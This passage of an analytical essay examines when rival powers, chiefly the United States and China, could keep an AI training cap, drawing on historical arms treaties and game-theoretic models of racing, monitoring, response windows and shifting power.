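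The unequal limits gave the treaty's Japanese opponents a slogan, but they may not have caused its collapse. Japan had also invaded Manchuria in 1931 and was turning away from cooperation with the Western powers in general, so an equal treaty might not have survived either. The United States and Britain would probably have refused equal limits in 1922, since both had to defend more than one ocean. Finke counts the treaty as a relative success, and fourteen years is a fairly long time for a limit on the main weapon of rival navies to last.

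If negotiators divided AI chips according to Epoch AI's latest estimate of each country's share, China would get about a seventh of the American allowance, much less than the three fifths that Japan found humiliating.

### Joining because the alternative has gone

Katō and India each compared joining with what would happen if they refused, and in India's case other states had made the consequences of refusing worse. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber built a general argument on such cases in *Ruling the World* (2000).

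A state can join an agreement without being threatened and still end up worse off than before. Suppose a state gets 5 from the way things are. A group of powerful states then sets up a new regime among themselves, and the state would now get 1 if it stayed out and 3 if it joined. It joins, and its government may even lobby to be let in, because the option worth 5 no longer exists. Gruber calls the powerful states' ability to remove that option "go-it-alone power". One of his examples is Mexico, which sought a North American trade agreement after Canada and the United States had already made their own. On this account, Mexico might have preferred that neither agreement existed, but it could no longer choose that.

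Gruber's argument undermines the usual inference that if states sign a treaty freely, they all gain from it. In Verdier's account, the founders worsen a holdout's position on purpose. In Gruber's, the powerful states may simply be pursuing their own interests, and the harm to outsiders is a side effect. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. The superpowers supplied nearly all the world's nuclear fuel until 1977, and they closed a loophole that had let non-parties buy it on easier terms than parties. This pressure was deliberate, but a country buying reactor fuel would have faced the same choice if it had not been.

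Gruber's claim is difficult to test because nobody can observe what a state would have received if the regime had never existed. The old situation might have got worse anyway. India would also have suffered from a thinner ozone layer, so it may have gained overall from the Montreal Protocol even though the trade ban pushed it to join, and Mexico may have gained from its agreement too. But the argument does show that a state's consent alone can't establish whether it gained.

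Go-it-alone power also requires that the powerful states be able to get what they want without the others. The United States and China could together cap most of the world's frontier training, but neither could do so without the other.

### Deep and shallow treaties

States comply with most of their treaties, and few treaties contain explicit punishments. Some scholars, notably the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that enforcement matters little. In their view, most violations come from unclear wording, weak administrative capacity or changed circumstances, and governments should resolve them through talks. They also distrusted sanctions because only major powers can impose them on their own, and mostly on weak countries.

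*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states tend to choose treaties they can keep. It compares them to school orchestras that make no more mistakes after their rehearsals are cut by 75%. A school board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

To compare treaties fairly, Downs and colleagues measure their depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties offer larger gains but make cheating more tempting. Their example has two states that would each set tariffs of 100% without an agreement. If one cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the agreement for some number of periods. For a tariff cut of 5%, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating. Even if the punishment lasts forever,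 the deepest cut they can sustain is about 37%, because with larger cuts a state gains more from cheating than it loses from the punishment.

The exact figures depend on the assumptions, including how much the states value the future. The general relationship is more robust and fits the three treaties fairly well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was shallow for Senegal, which had no nuclear programme to give up and signed without special pressure from the superpowers. It was deep for South Korea, where the superpowers used both threats and promises. The Montreal Protocol required a lot of CFC producers and included trade bans and a fund. The Washington treaty was deep but had no separate punishment. Each navy held back because the others would resume building if it broke the limits, and once Japan stopped minding that prospect, nothing else in the treaty restrained it.

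Barrett accepts the worry about shallow treaties but thinks both sides of this debate overlook participation. A treaty can include every state and be fully obeyed, yet achieve little because its drafters asked only for what the most reluctant member would accept. He also finds that cooperation is often hardest to sustain when it would do the most good, since the temptation to free-ride is then largest and the punishment needed to deter it may harm the punishers too much to be a credible threat.

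A cap on training at 10²⁵ FLOP would be very deep by this measure, since developers have already far exceeded it. The voluntary AI pledges made since 2023 are shallow. Barrett criticised the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for working on emission targets before asking what they could enforce. AI negotiators could likewise debate the right FLOP threshold before asking what they could enforce.

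### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leading states keep their nuclear weapons while the others agreed not to acquire them. A plan to deny chips to countries without frontier AI resembles this, but a training cap has to bind the leaders, because they are building the most dangerous systems. The treaty therefore doesn't show that superpowers would accept strict limits on themselves to reassure weaker states. It also had a clear way to define the nuclear states, as those that had set off a nuclear explosion before 1967. A cutoff date would soon stop separating the leaders in AI from the rest, because the frontier keeps moving.

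Giving up nuclear weapons cost most countries little economically, and the founders could offer civilian reactors in their place. In AI, the same training run may produce both a dangerous capability and the commercial product. A leading state could offer other countries access to its finished models, but it could later withdraw it.

A closer counterpart to the Montreal Protocol's trade bans would be a ban on selling chips to countries outside an AI agreement. Developers could move their training to those countries, much as CFC factories could have moved, so the parties would have a selfish reason to stop the sales. But CFCs had substitutes, and no substitute for frontier training offers the same power to a state seeking an advantage over its rival. The damage from CFCs also accumulated slowly, which gave the parties time to adjust the rules and bring in countries like India years later. Finke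 contrasts that roughly linear process with the exponential pace of AI. A single hidden training run might be enough to cause the harm the agreement was meant to prevent, while a hidden CFC factory only slightly delays the ozone layer's recovery.

The naval treaty is the closest match in some ways, since a few rivals accepted numerical limits on weapons they had not yet built. But battleships took years to build, in dockyards that were hard to hide. When Japan gave its two years' notice of withdrawal, the other navies had time to design and begin new ships before Japan could finish any. A new frontier data centre can take only a few months to build, and a state that already has the chips could start a forbidden training run without building anything.

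## When would two rival powers keep an AI agreement that nobody can force on them?

No third party is strong enough to make both the United States and China comply with a training cap, so only they could enforce it on each other, as with the naval powers in the Washington treaty. Whether they would comply depends on the value each expects from four outcomes. A country gets C if both hold back, R if both race, T if it advances while its rival holds back, and S if it holds back while its rival advances.

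Most people who model the AI race assume that a country does better when both sides hold back than when both race, and better when both race than when it holds back alone. They disagree about how well a country does when it races alone. If racing alone is better than mutual restraint, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both do worse than if they had held back. If mutual restraint is better, they face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual racing, because a country that expects its rival to race would rather race as well.

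### The dispute over the payoffs

The argument that rivals face a prisoner's dilemma usually rests on relative power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a security payoff equal to its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. A country that slows down alone for safety lowers its own payoff, so both cut their safety work to the minimum. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, because the payoff doesn't include a catastrophe. The paper leaves it out because it considers a rival's superiority an immediate danger and losing control of AI a prospective one.

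*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment.

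Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make racing a terrible idea. Racing makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage. But a rival that expected this might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow the government.

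Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with numbers. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing while the rival holds back is worth 2, mutual racing is worth 1, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which doesn't match the game they describe.) If a country thinks its rival is complying with probability q, the expected value of holding back is 10q and that of racing is 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above one ninth. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. That conclusion depends heavily on the 10, though. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each side would need to be more than 50% sure that the other was complying.

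They also describe a case in which a government that cares only about survival would still race. It thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building it to below 10% before restraint looked safer.

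Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the disagreement to one inequality. Two countries each develop AI at either a cautious or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the cautious one still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost K for the extra danger. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

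(0.5 − x)(A − B) > K,

and a trust dilemma if K is larger. To take invented numbers, suppose that winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the cautious country keeps a one-in-four chance of winning. Accelerating then gains 0.25 × 8 = 2, so restraint is stable if the shared danger costs more than 2. A second racer adds no danger in this model, so a country always answers acceleration with acceleration, however large K is.

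Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly whether to race until one of them achieves the breakthrough. The threat of racing later can then support restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as the breakthrough is probably many rounds away and cautious development brings greater benefits in the meantime. The threat does little to deter a country that expects the breakthrough next month.

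A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be for a mutual pause to be better than building superintelligence alone. If nobody builds it, both sides get 0. A country that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't. The pause is therefore better if the probability of catastrophe is above W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size.

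The harm from losing the race doesn't appear in that formula, because a rival that has really stopped can't win. That harm matters in the model by Abraham and colleagues, where a cautious rival keeps developing and may come first anyway. This suggests that two rivals could keep an agreement to stop more easily than an agreement to be careful, provided each can tell that the other has stopped.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs that two conditions are enough to leave everyone worse off: each actor always does better by defecting, and everyone would do better if all cooperated than if all defected. Dasdan says only that AI development has this structure if its payoffs meet those conditions. The two camps disagree about whether the payoffs do, not about the mathematics.

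### How dangerous the race would have to be

Two papers from 2026 derive thresholds at which restraint becomes possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. A pausing state can still reach superintelligence first, so "pause" here means something close to slow, careful development.

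Whether two rival powers race or pause depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win, which is set at 1. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that both race if the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a trust dilemma, in which each would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a believable promise to share the benefits would make restraint easier to sustain. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

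Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing, because it depends on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be, and those beliefs are changing. Their evidence for this change is mostly open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and new testing institutes. This seems to be weak evidence about the governments that would have to observe a moratorium, one of which has rejected central international control of AI.

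*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a danger that builds up over time. Two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety improves at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the fastest possible development. There is no danger while capability does not exceed safety. Once it does, either firm's progress can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. The suitably averaged danger of racing is h.

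If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If h is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep pace with safety. Between these thresholds, either outcome can last. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and h = 0.9 falls between them. In this middle range, a firm that slows down alone gives up its lead and gets only a short period of safety, because its rival keeps racing.

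Greater rivalry (a larger β) lowers the first threshold because racing together then brings so little profit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats rivalry only as a reason to race and leaves out this reason for restraint. Whether two rivals can act on it depends on how soon each would notice if the other sped up.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms that can hide new models for a time. In the middle range, restraint then survives only if firms can't hide models for long, because otherwise a cheating firm can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. They model profit-seeking firms and say only that their results "might also apply" to the United States and China. A government would lose much more than profits in a disaster, which should make restraint easier, but it might also value a military lead for its own sake.

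### The two conditions in Gan's game

None of these models includes the cost of monitoring a rival. Gan (2026) adds this cost in *Agreements Have a Clock* and asks when two countries would willingly pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. Gan wrote the paper partly as a test for Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and then pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. The game assumes the less hopeful payoffs, those of a prisoner's dilemma (T > C > R > S).

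The leading country proposes a monitoring rate, m, which is the expected number of findings per month if someone is cheating. At m = 0.05, inspectors would take 20 months on average to discover a secret programme. If the follower refuses the proposal, both countries race. If it accepts, each country pays ηm, where η is the cost of one unit of monitoring. Each then either pauses or attempts a breakout, a secret advance beyond the agreed limits. The other country can still respond within a response window of w months.

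Suppose one country breaks out while the other complies. The inspectors miss the breakout for the whole window with probability e^(−mw), and the cheater gets T. If they find it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get R. A breakout is therefore worth

e^(−mw) T + (1 − e^(−mw)) R.

A country complies if C is at least as large as this. Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R)/(T − R), and taking logarithms gives the condition for deterrence:

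m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)).

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. If C were as large as T, ξ would be zero and deterrence would need no monitoring. This case borders on Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, where inspection serves only to reassure each side about the other.

Each country must also want to join. Cooperation is worth C − ηm after paying for monitoring, and refusing is worth R, so a country joins freely only if

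m ≤ (C − R)/η.

An agreement can hold if some rate of monitoring satisfies both conditions, which requires a window of at least

w ≥ ηξ/(C − R).

This formula applies to two countries with the same payoffs. If their payoffs differ, the country that takes more monitoring to deter sets the minimum monitoring rate, and the country with less to gain per unit of cost sets the maximum. Even when both face the same inspections, the more reluctant country limits how closely either can be monitored.

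The threat to restart must also be believable. A country that discovers a breakout will restart only if racing is better for it than waiting, so R must be larger than S.

### The example in numbers

In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. Developing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

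| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | C = 2.5 |
| It breaks out and nobody answers | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | T = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | R = 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | S = 0.6 |

The temptation is ξ = ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With η at 27, neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The shortest workable window is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

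If the window is 12 months, deterrence requires only 0.0319 findings a month. Monitoring at that level lowers each country's payoff by about 0.86, to 1.64, which is still above the 1.0 it would get from racing. If the window is six months, the necessary monitoring would lower the payoff by about 1.72, to 0.78, so both countries would refuse. The window changes as computing power grows and as the countries become more or less equal, which is why Gan puts a time limit on an agreement.

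Which dilemma the countries face depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe when only one of them advances. Gan sets it at 20%. If it were above 34%, with the other inputs unchanged, a country would do worse by advancing alone (T) than if both cooperated (C), and the game would become a trust dilemma. Two officials who agreed about everything else could therefore disagree about whether a rival would want to cheat, because one put that risk at 20% and the other at 40%.

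### What pressure does

Gan doesn't model sanctions. The following figures are a new calculation using Gan's formulas and numbers, and do not come from the paper.

Suppose sanctions make racing worse for the follower, lowering its R from 1.0 to 0.7, and nothing else changes. Its temptation falls to ln(2.5/1.8), about 0.329. The leader still gets 1.0 from a race, so it still won't accept more than 0.0556 findings a month. A breakout by the follower now has to leave the leader about 5.9 months (0.329/0.0556) to respond, instead of 6.9.

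Pressure could thus help an agreement hold, here by making the consequences worse for a follower that inspectors catch. Barrett similarly argued that the Montreal Protocol's trade bans deterred cheating as well as non-membership. With a window of six months for the follower and 12 for the leader, the agreement would hold only with the sanctions. The follower would end up with about 1.02, slightly more than the 1.0 it would get from a race without sanctions. Gruber's worry that a state may join freely and still be worse off doesn't apply here, though it could if the follower valued cooperation less than the leader or paid more for monitoring.

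Heavier sanctions soon stop helping. If they pushed the follower's R below its S of 0.6, the follower would rather wait than restart after discovering that the leader had cheated, so the leader could break out without fearing a response. Sanctions light enough to avoid this can't shorten the necessary window below about 5.6 months.

On these numbers, equal pressure on both countries would work better than pressure on only one. If racing were worth only 0.7 to each of them, the leader would also be willing to pay for more monitoring, and the necessary window would fall to about 4.9 months. But somebody would need the means to penalise the leader as well.

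The calculation leaves out retaliation and resentment, which could easily reverse the result. A government that signs under sanctions may value the agreement less, perhaps because its opponents at home call it a humiliation, as Japanese officers did with the naval ratio. A fall of only about 0.1 in the follower's C would cancel the benefit of the sanctions. If C fell from 2.5 to 2.3, the necessary window would rise to about 8 months, longer than without sanctions.

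### Where the result is weak

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so the 6.89 months is not a forecast. Halving the monitoring cost lowers the figure to about 3.4 months, and doubling it raises the figure to about 13.8. The necessary window would also fall, to 5.44 months, if the agreement committed the follower to match the leader's safety research and this lowered the risk during a pause from 10% to 6.8%.

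In this game, more danger can make the agreement harder to keep. If the chance of catastrophe rose above about 53% when both countries race but stayed at 20% when only one breaks out, a country would rather wait than respond to the other's breakout. No amount of monitoring would then deter cheating, because neither country would act on what the inspectors found. This problem doesn't appear in the one-shot models because they have no stage at which a country must carry out its threat.

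Deterrence in Gan's sense also offers limited protection, because a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time at the lowest rate of monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable. To keep that chance below 10% with a 12-month window, a government would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. A cautious defence ministry might well insist on that limit, since it couldn't be sure it had judged its rival's payoffs correctly.

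Even if a country's payoffs satisfy both conditions, it may still race. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium after both countries sign, because a country that expects its rival to cheat would rather cheat too. An agreement could hold under these conditions, but each country would still need some reason to expect the other to comply.

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the security a country loses by being inspected. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. In Gan's example, a security loss worth 0.3 to each country would lengthen the necessary window from 6.89 to about 8.6 months.

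Katzke and Futerman expect the loss to be small for superintelligence. They think inspectors could tell such a project from most civilian AI work, and that a state could protect its secrets by keeping military systems out of the data centres it uses for training. They add that this would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less hardware. Inspectors would then have to look inside many more data centres, including some that a government had good reasons to keep closed.

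## What happens to an agreement when one party pulls ahead or another catches up?

An agreement that suits two countries when they sign it may stop suiting one of them once their relative strength changes. If they can see the change coming, the country that expects to weaken may refuse to sign, or may act before it does. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, an idea they developed to explain why states go to war.

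### Why a weakening state may not wait

It is puzzling that rational leaders go to war, because fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, and some peaceful division of it would leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon traced the failure to find such a bargain partly to private information about strength and resolve, which each side has a motive to misrepresent, and partly to the lack of any authority that can hold states to their promises. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the lack of such an authority leads to war when power shifts by a large amount in a short time.

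Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries divide a prize worth 1 a year for ten years. One has a 70% chance of winning a war today but only a 30% chance from next year on. A war destroys a fifth of the prize, and the winner keeps the rest. Fighting today is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 to the declining country and 2.4 to its rival. A 60–40 split every year would give them 6 and 4, so both prefer it to war. But after the first year the rival could expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 9 = 5.04 from a war and only 3.6 from the agreed split, so it would demand more. The declining country can count on at most the whole of this year's prize plus what its weakened army could win later. That comes to 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 9 = 3.16, less than the 5.6 it expects from attacking now.

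The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the declining country's chance of winning fell by five percentage points a year, it would reach the same 30% after eight years, but there would be no war because a concession each year could make up for that year's loss of strength.

Inspection helps with private information, such as how strong each country is, but does little for the commitment problem, because inspectors can't guarantee what either country will do once it is stronger. Powell points out that Britain became readier to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. An accurate report that a rival is about to pull ahead might even prompt an earlier attack.

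In these models the rising state wants peace, because peace lets its power grow. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they entered the Second World War. The models therefore predict when a bargain is fragile better than they predict which state will break it.

### Which country would be the declining one?

In AI, either the state that is behind or the one that is ahead could undermine an agreement. If the Chinese government expected American laboratories to reach superintelligence first, it would have a reason to act before they did. The American government would have a reason to refuse a training cap, and use its lead while it had one, if it expected Chinese laboratories to catch up under the cap.

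*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, considers a leader that can either race or accept rough parity, and a second country that is permanently behind. The second country can try to cripple the leader's AI programme or wait. If more computing power improves AI gradually, attacking leaves the second country worse off than waiting. If capabilities jump abruptly, so that a small lead quickly becomes decisive, attacking may look like the less harmful choice. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence.

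The cap itself can cause a commitment problem. Powell's theory also covers disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A government that accepts a low cap this year may have less bargaining power when the parties meet to revise it. It might therefore refuse terms it would accept if they were sure to last.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan's game shows that an agreement can weaken even if the gap between the two countries' models never changes. The follower in this game advances in two ways. It does its own research, at a speed a, and it learns from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. When the leader pauses with a gap of G₀, the follower catches up after

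T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months, if its own research speed stays constant. It learns less from the leader as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. Gan takes a follower six months behind that would need 12 months to catch a paused leader, both figures from the developers of the Plan A scenario. For these to fit together, about four fifths of the follower's progress must initially come from the leader. Nobody has measured that share directly.

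The agreement in Gan's example stops frontier development but lets both countries keep installing chips, and compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. The later the follower starts a secret programme, the less time it needs to reach the leader. It needs 12 months if it starts on the first day of the pause, 8.61 months if it starts after a year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two years.

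With Gan's illustrative payoffs, the agreement requires a response window of at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months. At month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, compared with 1.0 from racing, so both would refuse it. Plan A's pause is supposed to last much longer than that, at five years.

When the agreement ends depends heavily on the inputs. It lasts only until month 10.9 if restarting takes a country two months, or if restarting is immediate and compute doubles every three months. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts until at least month 31.8.

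Powell's declining state can see its position getting worse, but in Gan's example the visible gap stays the same. Inspectors could confirm every month that the leader was still six months ahead and miss the change that mattered. They would also need to track how much compute each side could turn to a secret programme, and how quickly. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how quickly by the time between a government's decision to mobilise computing power and that capacity coming online.

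### How inequality changes the date

Gan then varies how unequal the two countries are. In the first rows below, the follower has more compute of its own and learns less from the leader, but remains six months behind. The last three rows vary how much strategic control the leader would win in a race.

| Case | Follower's catch-up time at the start (months) | Response window needed (months) | Agreement can hold until month |
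|---|---|---|---|
| Main example: follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed | 12.0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| 27% of the leader's speed | 9.1 | 6.89 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | 6.89 | 2.5 |
| 71% | 6.0 | 6.89 | never |
| Equal compute | 4.4 | 6.89 | never |
| Leader would win 45% of control | 12.0 | 5.39 | 25.7 |
| Leader would win 55% | 12.0 | 8.94 | 10.8 |
| Leader would win 60% | 12.0 | 11.15 | 2.9 |

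China may be closer to the third row than to the first. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. By Gan's square-root rule, a follower with that much compute would do its own research at about 37% of the leader's speed, and the agreement would end between month 2.5 and month 8. Gan doesn't make this comparison, which assumes that both countries devote the same share of compute to research and use it equally well.

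Unequal stakes affect the agreement through the follower's payoffs. If the leader would get 60% of control and the follower 40%, both in a race and under the agreement, the follower's payoff from cooperation falls from 2.5 to 2.14 and its payoff from a race falls from 1.0 to 0.76. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2, so the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating. Its temptation rises from 0.38 to 0.57 and the monitoring burden it will accept falls slightly, so keeping it in the agreement takes a window of 11.15 months.

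These results suggest that a gap in capability can help an agreement, because the follower has to close the gap before it can benefit from breaking out. Tilting the stakes towards the leader harms the agreement, because the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. Giving the follower a slightly larger share helps, because the follower's breakout, unlike the leader's, gets easier as the pause goes on. A negotiator might conclude that the United States should keep its technical lead and promise China at least an equal share of the benefits.

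The first half of that advice is less well supported than it seems, because Gan derives how long the leader has to answer a breakout by the follower but only assumes that the follower has 12 months to answer one by the leader. If growing compute shortens the follower's window too, and the leader needs 12 months' worth of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

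A wider gap could shorten the follower's window further, since a leader that is far ahead may have less left to do. By Gan's formulas, if the leader needed nine months' worth of progress, the agreement would end at month 5.7, and if it needed six, the agreement could never start. A lead might also shift the stakes towards the leader. Gan notes that these effects would work against each other and that the model doesn't link them. The model therefore can't show whether a larger American lead would help on balance.

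The game may also overstate the danger from the follower, because it treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In Gan's own simulation, the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower's breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because it permits a successful attack.

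### Can a leader promise restraint?

A follower might accept a widening gap if it trusted the leader not to abuse its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could earn that trust if it were on course for a decisive strategic advantage, the lasting ability to get its way against any rival. They doubt that AI will necessarily make such an advantage possible. But a rival might start a preventive war to protect its own survival if it merely believed the United States was on course for one.

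Assurances alone would achieve little. Fearon shows that other governments learn nothing from a statement that a government can make without risk or sacrifice, because it will say whatever serves it best, true or not. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

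Patell and Guest model the problem as a game in three steps. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It first sends a signal of restraint, losing m by doing so. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If the rival doesn't start a war, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it against the rival. Using the advantage is worth V to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and harms the rival more than the war would have.

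In the basic game, no signal can reveal which kind of leader the rival faces. An aggressive leader gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it will copy any signal the restrained one would send. An expense that the leader bears whatever it does later, such as maintaining a base, therefore doesn't reassure the rival. A penalty, m, that applies only if the leader breaks its word can work, because if m is at least as large as V, even an aggressive leader holds back and the rival no longer needs to know which kind it faces.

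Making m large enough is difficult. A damaged reputation matters less to a state that no longer needs other states' cooperation, and a sum that is enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. One of Patell and Guest's more concrete ideas is to place a large number of American chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American developers could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. The United States might try to retake them by force, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

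Other proposals would make abuse impossible instead of just deterring it. Countries could build AI systems that refuse to help attack another country, or weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Developers can't yet make such refusals reliable, and a rival would also need proof that there were no hidden systems. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept their most demanding measures today. They also suggest measures that need no new technology, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike.

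A government can also change after making a sincere promise. Patell and Guest assume that a restrained leader becomes aggressive with probability p. If domination would do the rival harm B and a preventive war would do it harm c, the rival stays at peace only if p is no larger than c/B. For example, if domination would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, war becomes the rival's better choice once p exceeds 10%.

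Modest reassurance could still help under the same 10% threshold. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and, if it does, a 30% chance that it will abuse that advantage. The combined risk is 15%, which is above the threshold. If new safeguards cut the chance of abuse to 18%, the combined risk falls to 9% and the rival prefers to wait. Patell and Guest therefore expect restraint to be much easier to demonstrate when rivals are unsure that the advantage is coming.

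A believable promise of restraint could also support a pause. Suppose the leader in Gan's example were bound to leave the follower a quarter of strategic control even after a successful breakout. By Gan's formulas, the breakout would then be worth 2.4 to the leader instead of 3.2. Cooperating is worth 2.5 before subtracting monitoring costs, so the leader would have no reason to cheat. (Neither paper makes this calculation.) But the follower would also do better by waiting than by restarting its own programme after discovering a breakout, so its safety would depend entirely on the leader keeping its promise.

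These obligations would fall mainly on the leader. Requiring both countries to deposit the same number of chips would do little to reassure a follower that had no prospect of dominating anyone. An agreement might therefore need unequal rules to give the two countries similar security.

### Review dates and adjustable limits

If the response window shrinks, an inspection standard that is adequate at the start will become inadequate. Suppose the standard requires inspectors to find any breakout within a year. If the follower cheats at month 12 and the inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but in Gan's example the follower overtakes the leader 8.61 months after it starts cheating. The parties could tighten the standard at each review or schedule an earlier restart. If they also commit the follower to matching the leader's safety research, the agreement can last until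 month 25.5.

The parties could limit new chips as well as training, which would slow the fall in the time the follower needs to catch up. That time falls only because the follower's research capacity grows, so it would stop falling if the stock of chips were fixed. Such an agreement would be much more expensive, because the same chips also serve paying customers.

An agreement may be weaker on its first day than some months later. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race that began at the start of the pause would carry an 80% risk of catastrophe. A leader that believed this would be too frightened to restart after discovering a breakout, so the follower could cheat safely. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to restart becomes believable. At Gan's standard monitoring cost, the agreement can then hold only until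 month 10.4.

Finke considers several conditions for raising the cap. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the months before it preparing for a surge. The parties could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap might cause one deliberately. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness would track the danger most closely, but experts would have to agree on how much progress is enough.

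Finke therefore recommends imposing the cap at once and giving a new organisation five years to propose the conditions for raising it. If the parties can't agree on those conditions by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

Powell's argument supports raising the cap in small steps, as Finke also envisages. If compute kept doubling every six months, each country's stock would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Ending the cap all at once would free that hardware for frontier training, and the country with the most chips could move ahead very quickly. The other country would expect this and might break the agreement first. Smaller steps would leave time to renegotiate between increases, but the parties would have to settle the schedule early, before the country with more chips could do better by waiting for the cap to expire.

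### Leaving the agreement

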